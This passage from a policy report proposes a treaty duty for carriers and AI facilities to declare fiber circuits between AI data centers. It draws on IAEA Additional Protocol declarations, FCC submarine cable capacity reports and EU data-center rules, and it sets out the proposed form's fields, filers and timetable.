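| 1 | 3-21 | (i) | Rotating Machines Inc., 17 Cook St., Palo Bajo; building RA-18 | Makes rotor tubes and assembles centrifuges for the pilot enrichment plant. Capacity about 200 a year; 20 made in this period. Some areas will need managed access. |

The IAEA asks what the workshop makes, how much it can make and where it is, with an address exact enough for an inspector to find it. The entry contains no drawings, customer accounts or production logs. Managed access means a visit with agreed limits to protect secrets.

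The number 3-21 refers to entry 21 of declaration 3, Ruritania's list of buildings on the same site. That entry describes RA-18 as a one-story enrichment center of 1,070 square meters, about a third of it leased to a government laboratory. A separate research declaration lists the laboratory's work on laser enrichment in the same building, and the next year's update shows the laboratory leasing half the space. An analyst can therefore compare three descriptions of one building and ask whether the workshop's output makes sense for the pilot plant next door.

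Cross-references like these would suit circuits well. Each circuit entry could give the register numbers of the AI facilities at its ends. If only one end had a number, the treaty body would know to check the other end next.

The guidelines aren't binding, but with minor exceptions every state that filed before 2004 followed them. A common format matters more for circuits than for centrifuges, because one route may cross the networks of several carriers, each with its own names for buildings and cables.

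### The right to visit

Under the protocol, inspectors can check declarations through visits known as complementary access, which go beyond the routine inspections of the older agreements. They may selectively visit any place on a nuclear site to make sure that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. They may visit an Annex I factory outside a site only to resolve a question about whether the state's information is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in that information.

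The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with the reasons for the visit. If inspectors are already on a site for other work, two hours' notice is enough, or less in exceptional cases. The state usually gets a chance to clear up the agency's question before the visit. The protocol also bars the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so most entries never lead to a visit.

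At an Annex I factory, inspectors can look around, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records, and take environmental samples. The samples are especially valuable because enrichment and reprocessing release tiny particles that inspectors may find on surfaces long after the work has stopped. The IAEA can also ask to take samples at a location the state hasn't declared. If the state can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at neighboring places or by other means.

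Selective visits, short notice and a chance to explain would also work for a carrier's equipment rooms. Environmental sampling has no equivalent there. An inspector can test whether a fiber carries light today, but the glass keeps no trace of what it carried last month. Evidence of past use would have to come from orders, invoices and equipment logs, which a carrier or its customer can delete or falsify. Inspectors' right to examine production and shipping records is therefore the most useful part of the precedent, and a treaty on circuits would need to add a minimum period for keeping records.

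Most countries have accepted the nuclear Additional Protocol. On 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with additional protocols in force, including 138 with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six appear to be the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and India. Their protocols differ significantly from the model, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). Mayhew writes that such states choose which elements of the model they will implement.

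This is a poor precedent for a compute agreement. The states with the most AI chips would be the ones whose circuits mattered most. If they could choose their own duties, as the nuclear powers did, the treaty body would get the least information from the states it most needed to monitor. National-security exclusions would reduce that information further.

Even with a full protocol, the IAEA needs time to become confident that a state is hiding nothing. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's findings for 2025, gives the results for the 138 states with both kinds of agreement. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 63, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. A treaty body for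 AI should expect a similar delay between receiving a state's first list of circuits and confirming that the list is complete.

### Specialized goods and ordinary fiber

Annex I lists 15 activities, including manufacturing centrifuges, heavy water, reactor control rods and machines for chopping used fuel. Mayhew describes them as key chokepoints on the way to weapons-usable material. Most countries have few such factories, if any. By contrast, long-distance fiber runs through nearly every country and serves every industry.

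A fast circuit also does badly on the test Hooper described. It isn't sufficient evidence of joint training, because the same link may carry backups or finished models. A dedicated circuit isn't strictly necessary either, since low-communication training can use ordinary internet service. Like beryllium, a fast circuit would only suggest a forbidden activity.

But Annex I is broader than the test implies. It also lists nuclear-grade graphite, and one sample declaration includes a Ruritanian company that produces about 600 tonnes of it a year, all but about 10 tonnes for non-nuclear uses. So a mainly non-nuclear market doesn't by itself rule out a duty to report.

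Graphite counts as nuclear-grade only if it is denser than 1.50 grams per cubic centimeter and has impurities equivalent to less than 5 parts per million of boron, so a factory can test its own product to learn whether it must report. A carrier cannot test fiber this way, because a strand between two AI facilities can be identical to the one beside it that serves a bank. Only the addresses at the ends set it apart. The duty therefore would not work as one more item on a list of sensitive technologies. Carriers would need a list of AI facilities to compare with their customers' addresses, and the national authority would have to keep that list up to date.

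### Better precedents elsewhere in Article 2

The rule on nuclear sites is a closer match, since it also starts from an address. A state must describe every building on a site, whatever its purpose, and the sample declaration for a Ruritanian power station includes a 70-square-meter cafeteria and the electrical substation. The duty largely ends outside the site. The IAEA says in its guidelines that states need not declare installations for normal utilities, such as substations and sewage works, unless they are on the site.

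If a treaty applied this rule to AI facilities, the state would describe the fiber entrance and the equipment room but could treat the cable beyond the fence as an ordinary utility. The treaty body needs to know where the cable goes, and the declaration would leave that out. A duty to declare circuits would therefore have to depart from the nuclear model and cover the connection to its far end.

The IAEA's power to ask about connected places comes closer to fitting fiber. If the agency thinks that a building outside a site may be "functionally related" to the work inside, it can ask the state what goes on there and who runs it. In the sample request, the agency asks about buildings 2.4 kilometers from the Ruritanian research center. The state replies about five weeks later that one is a private machine-tool factory and two are warehouses where the state railway stores heavy transport casks.

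A circuit between two buildings is the kind of functional relationship this article is about. But the IAEA has to identify a building before it can ask about it. Inspectors may notice a suspicious warehouse two kilometers from a nuclear site, on a satellite image or from the road. A building connected to an AI site could be 1,000 kilometers away in an industrial park, and nobody would think to ask about it. Carriers' declarations would identify the places to ask about, and the state could then explain each one, much as it does under the protocol.

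The Additional Protocol offers two models for declaring dark fiber, which is installed but unused. Under Annex I, states need not report a general ability to make centrifuges if they aren't making any. Applied to fiber, this rule would exempt unlit strands between AI facilities, even though a customer could light them at short notice. The article on uranium mines, by contrast, covers temporarily closed mines as well as active ones, and the sample entry for one idle mine gives a capacity of 40 tonnes a year. A duty to declare circuits should follow the rule for mines and require operators to report the number of strands and whether they are lit.

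The protocol also covers exports split into shipments below the reporting threshold. A state must report any export of more than 10 metric tons of uranium for non-nuclear uses, and it must also report smaller shipments to the same country if they total more than 10 tons in a year. A capacity threshold for circuits could include a similar clause that adds together all the wavelengths between two AI facilities.

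### A register to check against

The expanded declarations add to the material accounts described earlier. The IAEA already knows how much uranium and plutonium each state reports, where it is and what inspectors measured, so it can check whether the mines, factories and imports in the new declarations fit those accounts. For example, a country that reports a large stock of reactor fuel but no fuel factory ought to have imported the fuel.

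Circuits can't provide this kind of foundation. Nuclear material doesn't vanish, so what goes into a plant must come out, decay or remain inside. Data can be copied any number of times and leaves no material behind in the link that carried it, so comparing traffic in and out wouldn't reveal that something was missing.

Chips can be counted in much the same way as nuclear material. Suppose a facility's register shows 12,000 chips in January. During the year 3,000 arrive and the operator scraps 500, so the books show 14,500. If inspectors find 14,300, then 200 chips are unaccounted for. Counting chips is easier than weighing plutonium in pipes and tanks, because chips come in whole units and can have serial numbers.

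A chip register would let the treaty body check circuit declarations against a second record. A carrier might report a large circuit from a registered AI facility to an address where the register shows no chips. Without the register, the treaty body would not know to ask whether that address is an ordinary storage center or a hidden chip hall.

The nuclear system had used material accounts for about 25 years before the model protocol was introduced. A compute agreement would probably have to create both layers at once, while millions of chips were already in use. Its opening inventory would be the weakest part, particularly in countries where smuggled chips never entered the records. North Korea's dispute with the IAEA also began with an opening declaration that didn't match the evidence. So in the first years, a mismatch between circuits and chips might often mean that the register was wrong.

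### Lists that stopped changing

The protocol's drafters expected technology to change, so Article 16 lets the IAEA's Board amend either annex on the advice of a working group of experts. An amendment takes effect four months later, without states having to ratify the protocol again. The procedure is unusually easy for a treaty, but Mayhew found that by 2022, 25 years after the protocol was approved, the Board had never used it.

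He identifies three activities that Annex I leaves out. The first involves accelerator-driven systems, which use a particle accelerator to supply neutrons to a reactor core that can't sustain a chain reaction by itself. One of these systems could produce three to four kilograms of plutonium a year, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a possible bomb. The second is extracting tritium, and the third is making breeding blankets, which surround a reactor core to produce plutonium or tritium.

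Annex II has aged too. It identifies certain reactor pumps by an American engineering standard that has since been revised, and it covers centrifuge parts only between 75 and 400 millimeters in diameter. It also omits equipment for making uranium tetrachloride, the raw material for the magnetic enrichment method Iraq used in the secret program that led to the protocol.

Mayhew presents his cases as illustrations, and the gaps are smaller than they first appear. The annexes were meant to add to what the IAEA knows about a country, and other declarations cover some of what they miss. For example, a state must still report any reactor it builds, even if the exporting country didn't have to report the sale. A circuit below a capacity threshold, however, might not appear in any declaration unless the AI facility also had to declare its connections.

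Another of his examples is directly relevant to setting that threshold. Annex II exempts exports of "zero energy" reactors, defined as those designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. But a reactor can also use thorium fuel, which produces uranium-233 instead of plutonium, and uranium-233 can in theory also be used in a bomb. Because the exemption counts only plutonium, a thorium-fueled reactor of any size may fall outside the list.

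A capacity threshold has the same flaw. In early 2023, negotiators might reasonably have chosen 1 terabit per second, which is low enough to cover synchronous training of a trillion-parameter model. Just over three years later, Google published Decoupled DiLoCo, which might let a developer train the same model with less than a tenth of that capacity.

An easy amendment procedure doesn't solve this if states can't agree to use it. In 2005 the IAEA's members set up Committee 25 to consider ways to strengthen safeguards, including an update of the annexes. It met six times in two years without reaching consensus on any recommendation. The Board had amended the list on which Annex II is based in 1994 and 1996, when reporting was still voluntary, but changing the list became harder once it created legal duties.

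The treaty should therefore avoid numbers wherever possible, which is another reason for a duty that covers every dedicated circuit at an AI facility, whatever its capacity. If the treaty body used a capacity figure only to set its own priorities, it could revise that figure the way the IAEA revises its guidelines, without a vote on legal obligations. The definition of an AI facility is harder to write without a number because it depends on how many chips a building holds. That number could become outdated, since a thousand future chips may have the computing power of many thousands today. The treaty could make the number expire every two years unless members renewed or replaced it. If it expired, a much lower number already written into the treaty would apply and cover more buildings, so states that wanted a narrow duty would have a reason to agree on a new number.

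## What do telecom regulators already make carriers report?

Every year about a hundred companies tell the US government how much capacity they hold on the undersea cables between the United States and other countries. Section 43.82 of the regulations of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, requires these reports. The rule is the closest working example of a duty to declare circuits, although it has nothing to do with AI. Private companies report in a common format, under threat of penalties, the capacity they own or rent. The FCC has published an estimate of what the reporting costs and, for several years, a comparison of two separate sets of figures.

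The rule applies to companies with a cable landing license, which permits them to bring an undersea cable ashore in the United States. It also applies to common carriers, which sell telecom service to the public, if they have capacity on such a cable. Both must report by 31 March what they held on the previous 31 December.

### Six figures for each cable

The FCC's *Filing Manual for Section 43.82 Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026) requires six capacity figures for each cable, in gigabits per second. The right-hand column shows figures for an invented company.

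| Column | What the company reports | Example (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Capacity it owns | 10,000 |
| (b) | IRUs: capacity obtained from others, minus capacity granted to others | −2,000 |
| (c) | Leases between carriers: capacity rented from others, minus capacity rented to others | 500 |
| (d) | Net capacity, the sum of (a) to (c) | 8,500 |
| (e) | Activated (lit) capacity | 3,000 |
| (f) | Capacity not yet activated | 5,500 |

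This company owns 10,000 Gbit/s of capacity, has sold long-term rights to 2,000 of it and rents 500 from another carrier. Subtracting the 2,000 prevents double counting, because the buyer also reports that capacity if it has to file. But the columns don't show who the buyer is.

An officer of the company must certify that the figures are accurate and complete, and the FCC won't accept a report without the certificate. Companies must keep supporting records for three years and hand them over on request. They can be fined for filing late and prosecuted for giving false information. A company that cannot give exact counts may estimate them, but if it uses statistical sampling, the margin of error must be no more than 1 percent. That is stricter than the Additional Protocol's standard of "every reasonable effort".

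### What filing costs

The FCC's *2022 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables* lists 104 filers, including Microsoft and subsidiaries of Google, Meta and Amazon. Google's subsidiary, GU Holdings, reported as the operator of nine cables, more than any other company. Cloud companies must report because every cable needs a landing license, even if its owner sells no service.

The official cost estimate appears in *Annual Circuit Capacity Reports* (April 2026), a statement the FCC prepared for the White House budget office. The estimate assumes 133 filers because the FCC plans to extend the reporting to cables that connect two points within the United States.

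| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own staff | 133 filers × 21 hours × $31.98 | $89,320 |
| Outside lawyers | 40 filers × 1 hour × $300 | $12,000 |
| FCC staff | 532 hours at two pay grades | $47,074 |

Together these come to just under $150,000 a year, or about $760 per company. The FCC previously estimated 1,368 hours for 90 filers, about 15 hours each. The new estimate is higher partly because it includes fields the agency wants to add.

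These figures are probably too low. The FCC uses a paralegal's wage and adds nothing for overhead, although engineers and a company officer also have to work on the report. The FCC, which wants the data, also forecast the figures rather than measuring what companies spent.

A declaration duty for AI circuits would take more work, because carriers would have to compare customers' addresses with a list of AI facilities. Suppose 1,000 US carriers and fiber owners each spent 105 hours a year on it, five times the FCC's figure, at $100 an hour. The total would be $10.5 million, or $42 million if they had to repeat all the work every quarter. Even the higher figure is only about 0.05% of the $90 billion construction cost of Epoch AI's imagined network, so paperwork is a weak argument against the duty, although it might still burden a small rural carrier with one AI customer.

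### Two reports on the same cables

Until 2025, companies filed two reports on cables, which the FCC (2022) describes in its release of the 2021 data. In the operator report, a cable's licensees gave the whole cable's current capacity and the capacity they planned for two years later. In the holder report, each company gave its own holdings, in the six columns above. The holdings reported by all owners should add up to roughly the total capacity reported for all cables.

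The FCC published this comparison by region. The table converts the FCC's figures to terabits per second. A negative gap means owners reported more capacity than operators did.

| Region | Operators' total, 2022 | Owners' total, 2022 | Gap, 2022 | Gap, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 3,296.1 | 3,165.4 | 130.7 (4.0%) | 86.6 (3.6%) |
| Atlantic | 1,270.8 | 1,271.0 | −0.2 (0.0%) | −14.0 (−3.9%) |
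| Pacific | 707.6 | 676.4 | 31.2 (4.4%) | −11.1 (−4.3%) |
| Total | 5,274.4 | 5,112.8 | 161.6 (3.1%) | 61.6 (2.0%) |

A gap of 3.1 percent is reasonably small for two sets of reports from about a hundred companies, but it is large relative to what AI training needs. Synchronous training of a trillion-parameter model needs 1.6 Tbit/s between two sites, so the gap of 161.6 Tbit/s would be enough for about a hundred pairs of sites. A treaty body that checked only national totals could miss all of them, which is a good reason to compare reports circuit by circuit.

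In an earlier edition, *2015 U.S. International Circuit Capacity Data* (Tello 2017), the FCC attributed the gap to companies that hold capacity but don't have to file because they are neither US carriers nor licensees. In 2015, capacity holders reported 92.9 percent of the total that operators reported.

Missing filers can explain a gap only when owners report less capacity than operators. The FCC's *2019 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables* shows that owners in the Atlantic reported 14 Tbit/s more than the cables' operators did in 2019, so somebody must have miscounted, or the two groups were counting different things. The surpluses also made the worldwide gap look smaller by offsetting shortfalls elsewhere. Adding the three regional gaps without regard to sign gives 111.7 Tbit/s, or 3.7 percent of the operators' total instead of 2.0 percent. Errors on individual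 cables within a region can cancel out in the same way.

The size of the gap also depends on which column is used. Tello writes that the operators' total should ideally match the net capacity in column (d), but the published comparison uses the owned capacity in column (a). Using column (d) raises the 2022 gap from 3.1 percent to 11.3 percent because it includes IRUs and leases. If every buyer and seller filed, each sale would appear once as a minus and once as a plus, and columns (b) and (c) would add up to zero across all filers. In 2022 they added up to minus 437 Tbit/s. Barring errors, companies outside the reporting system had obtained that much more capacity from filers than they had supplied to filers. This would be the more useful number for a treaty body because it shows how much capacity has passed to unidentified users.

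### A definition that changed the totals

Some of the mismatch probably arose because companies interpreted "capacity" differently. The Taino-Carib cable, which links Puerto Rico with the Virgin Islands, had a reported capacity of 120 Gbit/s in 2017 and 40,400 Gbit/s in 2018. The FCC had clarified in December 2018 that companies should count all the capacity on a cable, unlit as well as lit. The 337-fold jump most likely occurred because the operator began counting capacity it had previously left out. The reported total for all cables rose more than sevenfold over two years, partly because of new cables.

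The FCC's 2025 order separates three quantities that the old manual had allowed companies to confuse. Available capacity is what a cable can carry with the equipment now attached to it. Planned capacity is what the company intends it to carry two years later. Design capacity is the theoretical maximum, regardless of the equipment attached. An AI agreement would have to make the same distinctions from the start. Otherwise, if one carrier reports the 800 Gbit/s now lit on a fiber pair and another reports the 51.2 Tbit/s that a similar pair could carry, an analyst might mistake them for very different links.

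### Why the FCC dropped the second report

The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures*, the order adopted on 7 August 2025, abolished the operator report, which covered a whole cable. Microsoft and an association of submarine cable companies had asked for this. Many cables have several owners, who had to share commercially sensitive information with each other to prepare the report. The companies also considered it redundant, since each owner already filed its own figures. The FCC agreed that some of the data overlapped. It decided to add up the owners' figures instead, and expected its clearer definitions to make the total reliable.

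The two reports overlapped, which made the second redundant but also let the FCC compare them. Suppose ten companies each own 20 Tbit/s on a cable and one of them fails to file. Under the old system, the operator reported 200 Tbit/s and the owners' figures added up to 180, so the FCC could see that 20 were missing. Now the cable appears to have a capacity of 180 Tbit/s. Staff might notice a fall from the previous year, or check the list of licensees, but they no longer have a second total for the same date.

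Of the 43 companies that filed operator reports for 2022, at least 41 also filed holder reports, which weakened the old check. A company that owned a whole cable supplied both figures and could make them agree. Comparing the figures could expose omissions and careless arithmetic, but was unlikely to catch a deliberate lie. A check on AI circuits would need two parties with separate records and, ideally, different interests.

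The objection that ended the operator report would apply less to such a check. That objection was that co-owners of a cable, who are often competitors, had to share figures they wanted to keep private. A carrier and the AI company that leases a wavelength from it already share the circuit's details, so each could report them to the national authority without learning anything new about the other.

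### Questions about fiber pairs and equipment

The order that removed one report also added several duties. Companies would have to report their capacity on domestic undersea cables. For each fiber pair they buy, sell or lease, they would name the cable, the landing points at both ends and the company that manages the pair. The same duty would cover spectrum, meaning a share of the wavelengths on a fiber. Licensees and carriers would also state whether they own or control the terminal equipment that sends and receives light at either end.

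The FCC was concerned about foreign adversaries, but the reason for its questions about fiber pairs also applies to AI sites. A committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign involvement in US telecoms told the FCC that a company with dark fiber in a cable typically lights it with its own equipment and staff. Such a company could have a connection "comparable to operating their own communications cable" without holding a license.

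Some cable companies argued that reports on domestic cables would cost more than they were worth, and an industry coalition said questions about terminal equipment had no demonstrable benefit to national security. The FCC replied that it had no information about who held capacity on domestic cables and that the companies had offered no evidence to ease its concerns. It did agree not to require companies to report capacity separately for each fiber pair, so the new entries would show where a pair runs but not its capacity.

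Most of these duties are not yet in force. According to the FCC's February notice, *Office of International Affairs Reminds Cable Landing Licensees and Common Carriers* (2026), the single report was in force but the other changes to it were not. The FCC was still seeking approval for those changes in April.

A later FCC order extends licensing and reporting requirements to companies that own or operate terminal equipment. It grants a blanket license to certain unlicensed companies, so they don't have to apply individually. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that several sections of this order are also delayed indefinitely. A blanket license could be a convenient way to bring private fiber networks under a declaration duty, since the government would not have to process thousands of applications first.

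### No equivalent on land

Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta runs over land, and section 43.82 doesn't apply to it. The United States appears to have no standing rule that makes companies report dedicated land circuits between two domestic addresses.

It once collected limited data on land circuits that crossed the border. Twenty-six carriers reported their active circuits to foreign countries for 2015, in units of 64 kilobits per second, the capacity of one traditional telephone line. Tello gives the total as 33,228,707 circuits, or about 2.1 Tbit/s. Each carrier gave one figure for the whole world, without routes or end points, because the regulator collected the data to calculate fees. By the 2019 edition, the published data covered only undersea cables.

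The nearest domestic precedent is a one-time data collection, also in 2015. To study competition, the FCC required sellers and large buyers of dedicated business lines to report on their 2013 connections, including many of the buildings served. This shows that carriers can produce data by address when a regulator requires it. But the data covers only 2013 connections, so it would not include AI sites built since.

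### Europe's power to ask

European regulators have broader powers but fewer standing lists. Article 20 of the European Electronic Communications Code, the 2018 directive that governs telecoms in the European Union, lets them require network and service providers to supply the information they need for their regulatory work, including detailed local information about networks. If the providers' answers are insufficient, regulators can ask other companies in telecoms or closely related sectors, which might include a cloud company with its own fiber.

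Requests must be proportionate, and regulators must give reasons for them. The power is for tasks set by European law, such as supervising competition and mapping broadband coverage. Enforcing a compute agreement isn't among them, so the EU or its members would probably have to add that purpose. Regulators could then fairly easily order a one-off inventory of circuits under the existing power, but a regular declaration would need its own rule.

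The Gigabit Infrastructure Act, a 2024 EU regulation, comes closer to a permanent register. It is meant to speed up the building of fast networks by letting companies share existing ducts, poles and similar structures. Telecom operators, public bodies and utilities such as electricity and railway companies must make available the location or route of these structures, along with their type and current use. The requirement covers many fiber owners that a duty on licensed carriers would miss.

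But the Act's definition of physical infrastructure explicitly excludes cables, including dark fiber. A register under the Act can therefore show that a duct runs past two AI data centers, but not whether any fiber in it connects them. National authorities would still have to ask about the fiber on a route, though they could use the register to find out whom to ask.

### China's plans for linked computing

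China's government wants to connect computing centers, which gives it a reason to keep track of them. In May 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued an action plan for interconnecting computing power. The plan calls for common standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, and for standardized connections among public computing resources nationwide by 2028. National, regional and industry platforms would collect the identifiers so that users could find and buy available computing power.

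An identifier of this kind describes computing on offer, much as an entry in a chip register would. It doesn't list the circuits that connect to that computing, and a company that uses all its chips for its own training may have nothing to offer. An earlier plan, from MIIT and other departments in 2023, dealt with the links more directly. It aimed to keep the delay on direct connections between data center clusters at the national computing hubs to no more than 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. Judging progress toward that target requires measuring the links.

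Neither plan appears to make carriers report individual circuits by end point, data rate and customer. The ministry may have much of this information anyway, since it supervises a few large state-owned carriers and can ask them directly. But other governments could not assume that this informal knowledge was complete, and an inspector could not compare it with anything. China would therefore need a written reporting duty under a treaty, just as the United States would.

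### Private fiber and the purpose of a circuit

Private land networks are the largest omission. A US company that carries only its own traffic over land has no equivalent of the landing license that the FCC could attach a reporting requirement to. EU regulators might be able to send such a company a specific request for information, but they would first have to know that the fiber existed.

None of these rules requires companies to report what a circuit is used for, either. The FCC's "activated" column combines capacity that customers use, capacity for the company's own traffic, reserves for repairs and idle capacity ready for immediate use. A cloud company that moved 20 Tbit/s from backups to AI training would report the same number before and after. Because companies report only what they hold on 31 December, a lease that began and ended within the year would not appear.

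The FCC's planned entries for fiber pairs would list the landing points but not the data centers beyond them. The agency could learn that a company controls a pair between Virginia and Spain without learning which buildings the pair connects.

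## What would the declaration contain, and who would file it?

A form for AI circuits would have to name the buildings that the FCC's planned entries leave out. The design below is new but borrows from existing forms. It follows the IAEA in its numbering and nil returns, the FCC in its capacity fields, and the European Union in having data centers file. Dates and figures without a named source are suggestions that negotiators could change.

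Each company would file with the national authority, which would join the segments of each route, number the route and send the treaty body one declaration for the whole state. If two companies gave different figures for the same circuit, the authority should pass on both, because a single reconciled figure would hide the disagreement.

### Four possible filers

| Filer | What it knows | What it may not know |
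|---|---|---|
| Carrier | For a leased wavelength: both addresses, the data rate, the customer and the dates | The data rate on dark fiber; where the customer sends the data next |
| Fiber owner | The route, the number of strands and its own lessee | The data rate; the final user and the final addresses |
| AI facility | Every circuit that enters, its lit capacity and its use | Circuits that tenants order for themselves |
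| Maker of transmission equipment | The model, serial number, buyer and delivery address | Which fiber the equipment lights; where the buyer moves it |

The AI facility's operator knows the most, and European data centers already report something similar. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (European Commission, 2024), a rule on energy efficiency, requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their total incoming and outgoing bandwidth each year, along with the traffic they actually received and sent. Verizon (2026), for example, reports 1.82 gigabytes per second in each direction for a data center in France. That is about 14.6 Gbit/s, but the label beside the figure gives the unit as gigabits, which would make the capacity one-eighth as large. A declaration form for AI facilities should specify a single unit to avoid this ambiguity.

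The European form has other weaknesses for this purpose. It doesn't require data centers to report where their links go, and it records their location only by municipality. It also averages bandwidth over the year, so a facility that had 1.6 Tbit/s for three months and nothing for the other nine would report 0.4 Tbit/s. The reporting threshold of 500 kilowatts is too high, since that much power can run roughly 400 H100 chips, 25 times the number that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Data centers may also take their figures from their telecom providers, which an AI form should forbid so that the two reports are independent.

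A company that leases out dark fiber doesn't see the data rate, but it can often tell whether a route longer than about 100 km is in use, because it usually rents the customer space and power for amplifiers in its huts along the route. A shorter route may have no huts, so the company may not have this evidence.

A regulator that licenses undersea cables may learn little about the companies that light the fiber, as has happened in the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Opposed to New Licensing for Subsea Cable Terminals* reports that the FCC admitted to having "incomplete information" on how many companies operate the cables' terminal equipment and who they are. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes a one-time survey of cable licensees to find out. More than a year after the FCC adopted the survey, INCOMPAS (2026), a telecom trade association, was still asking the agency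 to finish it before making more rules for this equipment.

Equipment makers could report deliveries much as states report nuclear exports. One of the IAEA's sample declarations lists three exported lasers with their maker, their serial numbers and the address where the buyer will use them. A maker of transponders could supply the same details. But large customers buy transponders in bulk, store them in warehouses and move them between sites, and others buy through resellers, so a delivery record can't show which circuit a transponder serves. Makers should therefore keep records and answer questions, but they shouldn't have to file routinely.

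The AI facility and the carrier or fiber owner would then each file routine declarations. If another company lights the fiber for the facility, that company would report the capacity.

### The fields

| Field | What the filer enters | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| End points | Chip-register number, address and coordinates of each building | Shows which sites could train together and where inspectors should go |
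| Fiber pairs | Number of pairs, with lit and unlit pairs listed separately | A customer can light an idle pair without any digging |
| Lit capacity | Gbit/s in each direction with the equipment now installed | Shows how much data the sites could exchange today |
| Greatest capacity | Number of pairs times a standard figure | Shows how far the link could grow on the same fiber |
| Fiber owner | The owner of each segment | Identifies who holds records of the route |
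| Holder of the right of use | Whoever controls the fiber under a long-term contract | The owner may have given up control for 20 years |
| Equipment operator | The company that runs the equipment at each end | It is the company most likely to know the data rate |
| Final customer | The company whose data the circuit carries, and its parent company | Lets the authority combine circuits leased through subsidiaries |
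| Start and end dates | Dates of the contract, first use and shutdown | The treaty body can compare them with the dates of declared training runs |
| Planned upgrades | Lit capacity expected in two years | Gives inspectors time to prepare |

To declare a cable's greatest capacity, owners could multiply their number of fiber pairs by a standard figure that the treaty body publishes and updates each year. If the figure were 51.2 Tbit/s per pair, which today's equipment can carry, an owner with three pairs would enter 153.6 Tbit/s. This would overstate what an old cable can carry, but it would be more consistent than having each owner guess.

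The right of use needs a broad definition. The FCC's manual defines an IRU as an arrangement in which the holder pays upfront for the whole term, so a company that paid for a 20-year term in annual installments might not count as a holder. The AI form should require the name of the company that controls the fiber, however that company pays for it.

Plans should count once a company has ordered the equipment, much as states report nuclear plans only once the responsible authorities have approved them.

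End dates need care because the fiber stays in the ground after a lease is cancelled. Scher and colleagues treat broken or surplus chips as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction. A fiber pair could likewise stay on the list as unlit until its owner disconnects it from the building. Filers would keep contracts and equipment logs for ten years, the same period for which the EU requires data centers to keep details of their measuring points and devices. The FCC's three-year retention period might be too short for investigating an old training run.

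### Where a circuit ends

Few long circuits run directly between AI facilities. Many pass through an exchange, where dozens of networks meet, or a carrier's building a few streets away. If the declaration treated a circuit as ending at the first of these buildings, a carrier could truthfully report that it had never connected two AI facilities.

A better rule would treat a circuit as continuing through any building where equipment such as a patch panel, an amplifier or a multiplexer only passes the signal along. The circuit would end at the first router, switch or computer that can store the data or send it somewhere else.

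A company could still put its own router in the exchange and split one long circuit into two. Each half would have an AI facility at one end, so carriers would have to declare both. The authority would treat the halves as joined if they met in the same building and served the same customer or its subsidiaries. If two different companies connected their circuits at an exchange, they would normally buy a short cable between their equipment from the exchange operator. That cable is also a dedicated path between two named points, so exchange operators should count as carriers.

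A company might also draw the facility's boundary to leave out the equipment room, then sell the room to somebody else. Under the IAEA's guidelines, a neighboring building that provides an essential service belongs to the nuclear site, and it should not matter who owns it. The agency also recommends that a state explain any boundary that seems to avoid a building. In the sample for Ruritania's research center, the state says it left out three buildings because it had sold them to private companies. A site map that stopped just short of an AI facility's fiber room should require a similar explanation.

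Carriers also sell guaranteed data rates between two addresses over equipment shared with other customers. For certain private-line services, the FCC counts such a guarantee as a circuit. The AI form should do the same, since a carrier could otherwise replace a declared wavelength with an undeclared service contract for the same speed.

### Adding circuits together

Circuits that run side by side add up, but a chain can carry only as much as its narrowest segment. Suppose an AI company leases 800 Gbit/s directly between two facilities. It also leases 600 Gbit/s from the first facility to an exchange, and 400 Gbit/s from the exchange to the second. The combined capacity between the facilities is:

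800 + min(600, 400) = 1,200 Gbit/s

If three different carriers supply the circuits, only the customer and the national authority can do this sum.

The calculation becomes harder when several routes share a segment, because the authority must not count that segment twice. The authority would then need a maximum-flow calculation, a standard method for finding the most traffic a network can carry between two points. It should also include routes that pass through another AI facility. If facility A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C can train together even though no carrier sells a circuit between them.

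### Finding the AI addresses

Carriers need a way to learn which of their customers' buildings are AI facilities. The authority could give every carrier a list, but states might consider the list too sensitive to share so widely.

The customer could pass on the information instead. Each AI facility would have 14 days after entering the chip register to give its number to every company that supplies it with circuits or fiber. Those companies would give the number to their own suppliers. A railway that leases fiber strands to a carrier, for example, would then learn that its cable is part of a route to an AI facility, even if it had never heard of the final customer.

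A facility that wanted to hide a link would withhold its number from that supplier. The authority would therefore also need to let carriers check customers' addresses against the register. It should also be able to ask any fiber owner for all its leases along a given route. Coordinates would help with these checks, because a large campus can have several street addresses and a carrier may use its own code for a building.

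### The timetable

| Filing | Company to national authority | State to treaty body |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | 200 days after the agreement takes effect | 240 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Annual update or nil return | 31 March | 15 May |
| New large circuit or upgrade | 30 days before first use | Within 7 days of receiving the notice |
| Emergency replacement | 3 days after first use | Within 7 days of receiving the notice |

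The first declaration would come later than the Additional Protocol's 180 days because carriers need the chip register first, and the MIRI draft gives states 120 days to file it. When a facility enters the register later, its suppliers would have 60 days from the day they receive its number.

The annual dates come from the FCC and the IAEA. Together, they would give the authority about six weeks to turn companies' reports into a state declaration. European data centers report their bandwidth figures by 15 May, which would be too late for this purpose.

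The update should cover the whole year, although the FCC asks only about 31 December. The IAEA wants states to report research one last time if it stopped during the year, and carriers should do the same for circuits. Carriers should also send a complete list each year. The IAEA assumes that an earlier entry is still valid if a nuclear update doesn't mention it, but this would work badly for circuits because leases end more often than factories close.

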